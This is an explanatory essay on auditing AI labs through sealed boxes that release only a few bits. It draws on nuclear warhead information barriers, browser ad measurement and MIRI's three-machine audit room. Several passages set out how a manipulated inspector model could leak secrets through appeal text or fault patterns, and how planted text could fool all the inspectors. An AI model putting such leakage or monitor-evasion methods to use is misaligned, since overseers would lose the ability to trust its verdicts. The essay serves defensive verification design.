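An innocent lab that triggers an alarm will want to explain itself, and explanations take up bits as well. The signed-plan protocol, in which the fictional company OpenBrain asked about work chats, lets the flagged party appeal inside the box. It rests on the idea that if an alarm is false, some piece of context must exist that would show this, and the flagged party is in the best position to supply it. That party has a limited time to respond in one of two ways:

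- **A small correction to the data.** If a typing error caused the alarm, the party corrects it and the box runs the check again.
- **A second question.** If the model mistook an internal product name for the name of a public figure, another query can establish what the name refers to.

The box evaluates both under prompts that the two sides have signed. The correction works well for typing errors but is risky in an audit of training code. A lab could delete the line that passes the chain of thought to the reward function, which would remove the violation from the file and clear the alarm. The inspector model would have to judge whether the change was trivial, and it may be wrong. A second question is safer because it leaves the files unchanged, but an innocent lab may lack the evidence to answer it, for instance because it has deleted an old log.

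To discourage labs from trying one excuse after another, the protocol records each appeal and its outcome in a public ledger that nobody can edit. An honest lab should occasionally succeed at the first attempt, while a lab trying many excuses would accumulate rejections. But the inspector model is open, so a lab can test appeals on its own copy and file only the one that works, which would make its record look like an honest lab's.

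When an appeal succeeds, the language model in the box also writes a few words for the ledger about what changed. The lab has to count those words as output. "Fixed a typo in a file name." has 28 characters, so at 8 bits each, a message of that length can carry 224 bits. A manipulated model could use it to publish all but 32 bits of a 256-bit key. An attacker who had a file encrypted with that key could find the remaining bits in about four seconds, at a billion guesses a second. One successful appeal could do more damage than four years of weekly answers.

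The ledger can do most of its job without free text. Suppose the lab may appeal an alarm up to three times, stops when an appeal succeeds, and the ledger appears at a fixed time. The auditor can observe eight outcomes:

- no alarm
- an alarm with no successful appeal, after zero, one, two or three attempts
- an alarm that the lab clears at the first, second or third attempt

Eight outcomes carry three bits. If the model also picks one of eight fixed reasons for each successful appeal, there are 29 outcomes, or about 4.9 bits. The auditor would then learn, for example, that the lab had corrected a typing error, but not which error.

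Another option is to hear the appeals before anything leaves the box and release only the final answer. That keeps the cap at one bit but hides the rejected attempts from the auditor, so the plan would need a strict limit on appeals. With unlimited private attempts, a lab would eventually find one that worked.

### Releasing more after an alarm

If alarms are rare, the lab and the auditor can keep the weekly bit and agree in advance to release more detail when it matters. For the chain-of-thought question, the plan might have three stages:

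1. Every week, the box releases "yes" or "no".
2. If it releases "yes" and the lab's appeal fails, it also releases which of 16 parts of the codebase the problem is in, and one of four size bands.
3. If the problem falls into one of the two largest bands, an evaluator reads the flagged files on the lab's premises and writes a report, which the lab can redact only under agreed rules.

Baker and colleagues suggest a similar escalation for ambiguous findings under an international agreement. An inspector could first request clarification, then carry out a focused investigation, then demand more intrusive checks in a narrow area. Temporary pauses of computing clusters and partial penalties would come last. Agreeing on the steps beforehand means nobody has to negotiate access in the middle of a dispute.

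The lab has to calculate the cap as if a hostile program used the second stage at every opportunity. The 16 locations and four bands make 64 combinations, so each week has 65 possible results: "no", or "yes" with one of the 64. That is about 6 bits a week and 313 a year, compared with 52 a year for the weekly yes or no alone. If the plan allows the second stage only twice a year, the yearly cap is 52 + 2 × 6 = 64 bits, and the record of appeals would add a little more. If a 3,000-character report replaced the six bits, the yearly cap would exceed 48,000 bits, so it makes sense to send a person to the files before sending long text to the auditor.

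The auditor could raise false alarms to get more access. An auditor who has manipulated the inspector model can make it release "yes" whenever the second stage would be useful, and the third stage would give an evaluator access to the files. Allowing only two unlocks a year limits what the box can release, but not what the evaluator sees.

The plan can make false alarms less rewarding. A different organisation could supply the evaluator, so the auditor who caused the alarm would never see the files. The third stage could also stay closed until a second inspector model, chosen by neither side, confirms the finding. If the evaluator finds nothing in the flagged files, the plan could require the auditor to explain the alarm or replace the model. These measures slow the response to a real violation, and a second model will sometimes wrongly reject one.

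The lab could abuse the limit too. If it planned to break the rule in the autumn, it could trigger two harmless alarms in the spring to use up the year's unlocks. The third alarm should therefore lead directly to a visit, without further detail from the box.

Some labs already give some evaluators more access than others, although the amount doesn't depend on an alarm. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers that Anthropic was developing in October 2026. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. The third tier adds access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have this access, along with company hardware and office space.

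Even these six people can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Reuters also reports, citing a person familiar with past dealings, that information the labs regard as crucial intellectual property can be relevant to a model's risks, which leads to disputes and redactions. A box with a small output might be most useful for this material. METR's staff could investigate everything they are allowed to read, and the box could compute answers to a few fixed questions about the customer data they can't see.

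### When the recipients want more

Web browsers already cap output at a few bits per event. Advertisers want to know whether people who click on an advertisement later buy something. They used to find out with third-party cookies, small files that let a company recognise the same browser on many websites. Apple's Safari has blocked these by default since 2020 and offers Private Click Measurement instead. It uses 8 bits to identify the advertisement and 4 bits to describe what the customer did, so an advertiser can distinguish 256 advertisements and 16 outcomes. The browser waits 24 to 48 hours before sending the report.

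Apple's system for app advertisements, SKAdNetwork, uses a 6-bit value to record what a new user does in the app. Since 2022, the detail an advertiser receives has depended on how many people installed the app through the same campaign. If enough people did, the advertiser can receive all 6 bits. For smaller groups, it receives only "low", "medium" or "high", or no value at all.

Google's Attribution Reporting system for Chrome allowed 3 bits about each event that followed a click, and 1 bit if the person had only seen the advertisement. But a click could produce up to three reports, each arriving in one of three time windows. Including cases with fewer than three reports or none, each click had 2,925 possible outcomes, or about 11.5 bits. Google's specification gives the same count. For about 0.24 per cent of clicks, the browser substituted a randomly chosen outcome. Each report also included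 a 64-bit number identifying the click, so the small cap applied only to information about what happened afterwards.

Advertisers objected that so few values couldn't express how much a customer had spent, and that the delays made it hard to adjust a campaign while it was running. Google offered a second kind of report for totals such as revenue. These reports combined many people's data inside a TEE and added noise. In 2024 the IAB Tech Lab, an industry standards body, concluded that Google's wider set of replacements for cookies couldn't support many everyday advertising tasks. Google disputed much of that analysis.

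In April 2025 Google decided to keep third-party cookies in Chrome, and in October it announced it would retire Attribution Reporting, citing low adoption of this and its other cookie replacements. Advertisers had little reason to accept a few delayed bits while third-party cookies were still available, though they had less choice in Safari, where Apple had blocked those cookies.

In an AI audit, the lab decides which channels exist, so it could present a weekly one-bit answer as a substitute for wider access and stop inviting evaluators in. The auditor can guard against this by making evaluators' visits a condition of the plan, so that if the lab cancels a visit, the auditor publicly stops vouching for the weekly answers.

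## Audits between rival states

The lab and the auditor can no longer rely on a chip that neither of them made if the auditor is a rival government and the lab's own government backs the lab. China would have little reason to believe an attestation signed by an American chip company, and the US would not let a Chinese chip protect its labs' training code. The filter still has to run on some machine, and each side will suspect a machine supplied by the other.

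Nuclear weapons laboratories have worked since the late 1980s on how to let inspectors verify a warhead without revealing its design. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) explains that past treaties avoided this problem by limiting missiles, silos and bombers, and attributing a set number of warheads to each. A treaty that limited the warheads themselves, including those in storage, would need inspectors to confirm that a closed container held a real one. A radiation detector can do this, because plutonium and uranium give off gamma rays at characteristic energies, but the full measurement would also reveal design secrets. The laboratories therefore developed the information barrier, a computer that analyses the measurement and shows the inspectors only a pass or a fail.

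### How the nuclear barriers worked

One of the first was CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology), which Brookhaven National Laboratory in the US proposed in 1988. Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues (2001), in *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements*, describe a gamma-ray detector connected to a custom circuit board with four removable memory cards:

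- The program card held the software that both sides had agreed on.
- The security card came from the inspectors. It held a check code for every word of the program, and the board stopped if a word didn't match its code.
- The template card was for the host country's secret reference data.
- The working-memory card held the measurement and lost it when the power went off.

CIVET had no operating system, and its keypad was a set of plain switches. The two sides could compile the agreed source code separately and compare the results byte by byte. The check codes were weak by today's standards. Each 16-bit word had a code of at most eight bits, so at least 256 different words shared each code on average, and a host that knew the codes might have been able to write a dishonest program that matched them all.

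Sandia National Laboratories developed TRIS, the Trusted Radiation Identification System, between 1999 and 2001. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes two identical computers in a welded steel case. The "red" computer reads the detector and handles all the secret data, and the "black" one runs the keypad and display. A steel plate about a centimetre thick separates them, and signals cross it as light through pinholes. Once the red computer holds secret data, it can send only whole numbers. For each number, the black computer displays a fixed message from its own list, so it acts as an output filter on a separate machine. A public key and a few other items also cross the plate, but only before any secret data arrive, so they can't carry secrets.

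To use TRIS, the two sides first measure a warhead that both accept as genuine. The red computer sorts the warhead's gamma rays into 17 energy bands and stores the result as a template. It then measures each new item the same way and scores how much its bands differ from the template, relative to the expected variation. Matching items should score about 1, and TRIS confirms any item that scores below 4.

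The host supplies the machine because protecting the host's secrets comes first. The inspectors therefore need a way to check it. They type in a number of their choice, and the machine uses it as a key to hash its own software. The result must match the one from an identical machine with software known to be correct. The host can't store the right answer in advance because it doesn't know the number. But a doctored machine could hash a clean copy of the software from hidden memory while running something else, so the inspectors have to examine the hardware too.

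The barriers did well in tests on real weapons at Pantex, the US assembly plant. *Template Measurement Approach* (Tewell, 2014) reports that three systems, including CIVET, clearly distinguished different types of weapon, although individual weapons of the same type were very difficult to tell apart. *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* (Yan and Glaser) reports that TRIS also identified weapon types reliably there.

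In August 2000, American experts demonstrated another barrier to Russian officials at Los Alamos. It measured a real weapon component and output a yes or no for each of six questions, including whether the component contained more than 500 grams of plutonium. The US had already disclosed that every plutonium core in its weapons contains at least that much, so a "yes" revealed nothing secret about the design. Russian scientists demonstrated their own system to a joint audience in 2009, and a Chinese weapons institute completed one in 2011.

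### Why nobody trusted the electronics

Despite these demonstrations, Kütt and Glaser (2019) conclude in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that thirty years of research had produced no viable barrier. A barrier is viable only if the host is willing to let it measure secret items and the inspectors have high confidence in the result. To gain that confidence, the inspectors may want to take the machine apart after the inspection, when the host fears that it still holds the measurement.

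The study of CIVET, a joint project with Russian experts, shows how many things each side would have to rule out. Someone could disguise a memory chip as a capacitor, or hide code in the software that produces a "pass" whenever it detects a certain radioactive label on the container. CIVET also used commercial compilers and software libraries for which the Russian team had no documentation. Vanier and colleagues suggest choosing components at random from a large batch and destroying some of them to look inside. That would catch a crude change, but researchers have since shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of its silicon. This leaves the layout the same, and even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal it.

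The designers of TRIS also found weaknesses in their own machine. *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)* reports that one component of the first version sat outside the protected case and another contained data that the software check didn't cover. Sandia completed a second version in 2011. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) presents a third, which keeps the red and black computers.

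Kütt and Glaser propose using very old chips instead. They built a barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer of the early 1980s whose 6502 processor has only about 4,200 transistors, all of which enthusiasts have mapped. Engineers designed the chip in the 1970s, so nobody could have planned a backdoor for a warhead inspection system that didn't exist yet. The prototype detected subtle differences between radiation sources in two to three minutes.

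Such a chip could easily run the output filter, but it can't run an inspector model. A model with eight billion parameters needs about 16 billion arithmetic operations for each word fragment it reads or writes. Even if a 6502 had enough memory, it would take more than four hours per fragment at one operation per clock cycle, which is a generous assumption.

Another approach uses detectors that contain no electronics. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) passed neutrons through two objects into such detectors and showed that the objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. In the warhead version that Yan and Glaser describe, the host first loads the detectors with the negative of the expected image, which a genuine warhead cancels out, leaving a blank. This works for comparing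 physical objects, but it offers no obvious way to read training code.

The electronics may not have been the only obstacle. In 1995 the US proposed exchanging data on warhead stockpiles with Russia, which declined to discuss the text. In early 2000, a few months before the Los Alamos demonstration, Russia was no more interested in a draft on monitoring warheads, and the negotiations that would have covered it never began. No treaty required a barrier, so neither government had to decide whether an imperfect one was good enough.

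### A sealed room with three machines

In a 2026 working draft for MIRI, Naci Cankaya gives up on finding a chip that both sides trust. Each side uses its own machines, and the two sides share only simple optical parts that both can inspect. The draft is meant for a treaty that might, for example, require labs to keep their models' chains of thought readable, or to run only approved models. An audit would go as follows:

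1. A device called a network tap copies all traffic that enters or leaves a group of the lab's AI servers. It hashes the traffic in fixed portions, without knowing what they contain.
2. The hashes go to the auditor. The lab receives a copy of the same signal, and recalculates each hash to make sure that the tap has sent nothing else.
3. The lab keeps the traffic itself, and a list of what each portion is supposed to be.
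4. At any later time, the auditor can pick some of the hashes at random and demand the data behind them.
5. The lab puts those data into a sealed room in its own building. The room holds at least three machines from separate supply chains. The lab trusts one, the auditor trusts another, and a third party trusts the third.
6. Each machine checks the data against the hashes, reruns the computation that supposedly produced them, and judges whether it obeyed the rules.
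7. If all the machines reach the same verdict, the room releases it to both sides. If they disagree, nothing leaves, and the two sides investigate.

The taps address whether the box reads what the lab actually runs, a problem that the weekly bit leaves to visiting evaluators. The lab has to account for traffic that the tap has already recorded, so it can't substitute a clean copy later. If it can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the audit.

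A tap that sends one 256-bit hash a second releases about 155 million bits a week, so counting possible outputs gives the lab no useful protection. The lab relies instead on recalculating every hash and on the difficulty of working backwards from a hash to the data. That is safe for long, unpredictable traffic, but portions that are easy to guess would again need a random number in the hash, and neither side should control that number. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) already has the two sides generate random numbers jointly where its version of the tap needs them.

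### One-way links that both sides can watch

The simplest shared part is the optical splitter, which can be just two glass fibres fused together so that light in one also enters the other. It contains no electronics that could hide a program, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. Splitters let the lab see exactly what the auditor's machine sends out, and let the auditor see whether the lab has passed the message on unchanged.

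The auditor sends demands into the room through a data diode, a link that carries signals in only one direction. The sending end has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving end has a sensor but no laser, which makes the one-way flow easier to check. The lab also monitors both ends for light travelling the wrong way.

The auditor's machine could hide a message in the brightness, colour or timing of its outgoing light. The lab therefore converts each signal to an electrical one and sends the same digits again with its own laser. Cankaya suggests sending them in batches or at random times. Batches at fixed times are safer, as with the weekly bit.

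### Agreement between the machines

With these links, neither side can forge a verdict alone. If the auditor's machine outputs a piece of training code, that output won't match the others and won't leave the room. If the lab's machine reports a violation as compliant, the auditor's machine will give a different verdict, which triggers an investigation.

For this to work, honest machines must produce matching results even though their chips round differently. Under the draft, the lab records the type of chip, the software versions, and how many requests the server handled together, so that each machine can reproduce the original arithmetic exactly. Cankaya has done this for a model with four billion parameters.

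A machine simple enough to trust is too slow to rerun a large model. The draft therefore gives each side some fast AI chips that it doesn't have to trust. These chips redo the computation without access to the result that the lab claimed, so a sabotaged chip can't fake a match. The simple machine then compares the two results.

This precaution is much weaker for the inspector model's verdict. A sabotaged chip that always outputs "compliant" will usually be right, because most of what the model inspects is compliant. The model's entire written reasoning is practically impossible to guess, so the machines should compare that inside the room and release only the verdict.

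Three machines also do not protect against planted text. They all have to run the same inspector model on the same files, so a passage that misleads the model will make all three give the same wrong answer.

### How much a disagreement can leak

The auditor's machine can't control what the room releases, but it can block a release. Suppose someone has programmed it to leak one bit of a secret. If the bit is 0, it works normally and the room releases the verdict. If the bit is 1, it gives a false verdict, the machines disagree, and the room releases nothing. The auditor learns the bit by seeing whether a verdict is released.

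Cankaya counts each such fault as one bit and wants the two sides to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate before becoming suspicious. But if the room releases a separate verdict for every check, the machine can also leak information through which check it spoils. With 1,000 checks and at most one fault, there are 1,001 possible outcomes (a fault in any one of the checks, or none), which can carry about 10 bits.

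The table shows how many bits the pattern of faults can carry, assuming the room shuts down at the third fault in a year.

| When the room releases a verdict | Verdicts a year | Bits from faults in a year |
|---|---|---|
| After each of a million checks a day | 365 million | 83 |
| After each of 1,000 checks a day | 365,000 | 53 |
| Once a day, for all checks together | 365 | 23 |
| Once a week, for all checks together | 52 | 14.5 |

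The fault budget is the same in every row, so the lab gains a lot by combining many checks into one verdict. As before, the verdicts count separately, because a manipulated inspector model could use them to send a message even when all three machines agree.

Hardware makes occasional errors, but a room that carries out a million checks a day should still be able to stay within a limit of two tolerated faults a year. The machines can repeat a check before anything leaves the room, and a random error is unlikely to occur twice. The auditor learns nothing from a repeat if the verdict comes out at the same time either way.

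The lab can also misuse faults. Its machine could disagree whenever the others find a violation, so that the auditor sees a fault instead of a "yes". With a limit of two faults a year, the lab could hide at most two bad verdicts before a third fault shut the room down. The third party's machine may help show who is responsible, since suspicion falls on the lab if that machine agrees with the auditor's. Telling the auditor which machine dissented adds another 1.6 bits to each fault.

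An auditor who learns of a violation will want to know where it is. The draft suggests that the room could release the hashes of the suspicious data. If the auditor has demanded 10,000 items, releasing the hash of one of them reveals 13.3 bits, however long the hash is. If the room may release up to three hashes, it can reveal about 37 bits.

### Capping what leaves the data centre

The audit room limits what a rival state can learn from a lab. Two 2026 proposals use similar arithmetic for the opposite purpose, to stop a lab from getting the results of secret work out of a monitored data centre. A lab could still use declared machines for computing that a treaty forbids, but the work would be of little use if the results had to stay inside.

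*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes sending all the data centre's traffic through an auditor-owned device that records commitments to the traffic. From time to time, the auditor picks an output at random, and the lab must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs would have predicted it. Any part of the output that the computation can't predict could carry a hidden message.

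The amount of data that could be smuggled out is easy to calculate. If the permitted computation gives a word fragment a probability of p, the fragment contains −log₂ p bits that the computation doesn't explain. That is one bit for a probability of one half, and about 0.0014 bits for a probability of 99.9 per cent. A data centre that sends out a million fragments a second could smuggle out a million bits a second in the first case, and about 1,400 in the second. Exact replay of the computation would reduce this to zero.

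Such a check would miss some hidden signals, such as those carried in the timing of messages or in unused fields of network packets. Cankaya and colleagues propose a tap that removes these signals as the traffic passes through.

The lab could also bypass the cable and send data by radio or through the power lines. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that limiting such leaks to a few thousand bits a second is much cheaper than blocking them completely. Based on a three-week study, it estimates that the materials for these limited defences would cost less than 1 per cent as much as the computers they guard.

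A few thousand bits a second would be far too much for the audit room, where a 256-bit key could leak in a fraction of a second. Whether that rate is acceptable for a data centre depends on what the lab wants to get out. At 5,000 bits a second, sending out a secretly trained model with one trillion 8-bit weights would take about 50 years. But the lab could keep the model inside and send out only its answers. At eight bits per character, the same channel could carry about nine million words a day, enough for a secret research project. The limit therefore helps prevent a model from being stolen or moved, but the auditor needs random checks to catch secret use of one.

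### What exists so far

Most of this is still on paper. The table shows the state of the main parts, according to MIRI's draft.

| Part | State |
|---|---|
| Network taps | In commercial use, for example at the Frankfurt stock exchange |
| Hashing at full network speed | Largely solved in research, but no known product |
| Removing hidden signals from traffic | University prototype on a programmable switch |
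| Exact replay of a model's arithmetic | Proof of concept, not yet fast |
| Sealed room with three machines | Design only |
| Secure alarm when the machines disagree | Unsolved |

The draft also leaves basic practical questions open, including how to power the room without creating a way out for data and where to put the auditor's end of the link. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their tap to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* likewise only sketches a plan for a prototype.

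Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the room, because the auditor's machines would never touch the lab's data. In one test that the draft cites, a single GPU took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 word fragments. If each check took that long, the GPU could complete about 750 a week, and by the rule of three, 750 clean checks would put the violation rate below 0.4 per cent. But these proofs show only that the lab ran the computation it claims. To prove a judgement about its code, the lab would have to prove the inspector model's entire run, which could be far longer.

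Training is harder to monitor than everyday use. A few hundred chips can answer users' requests on their own, so a tap on their outside connection captures all the relevant traffic. During a large training run, chips across the whole cluster exchange enormous amounts of data. The auditor would have to treat the entire cluster as one sealed unit, or tap the much faster links inside it, and engineers are still testing whether that is practical.

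None of these devices can check a data centre that the auditor doesn't know about. To find those, governments would have to track where chips go after they leave the factory. The draft does not cover that tracking.
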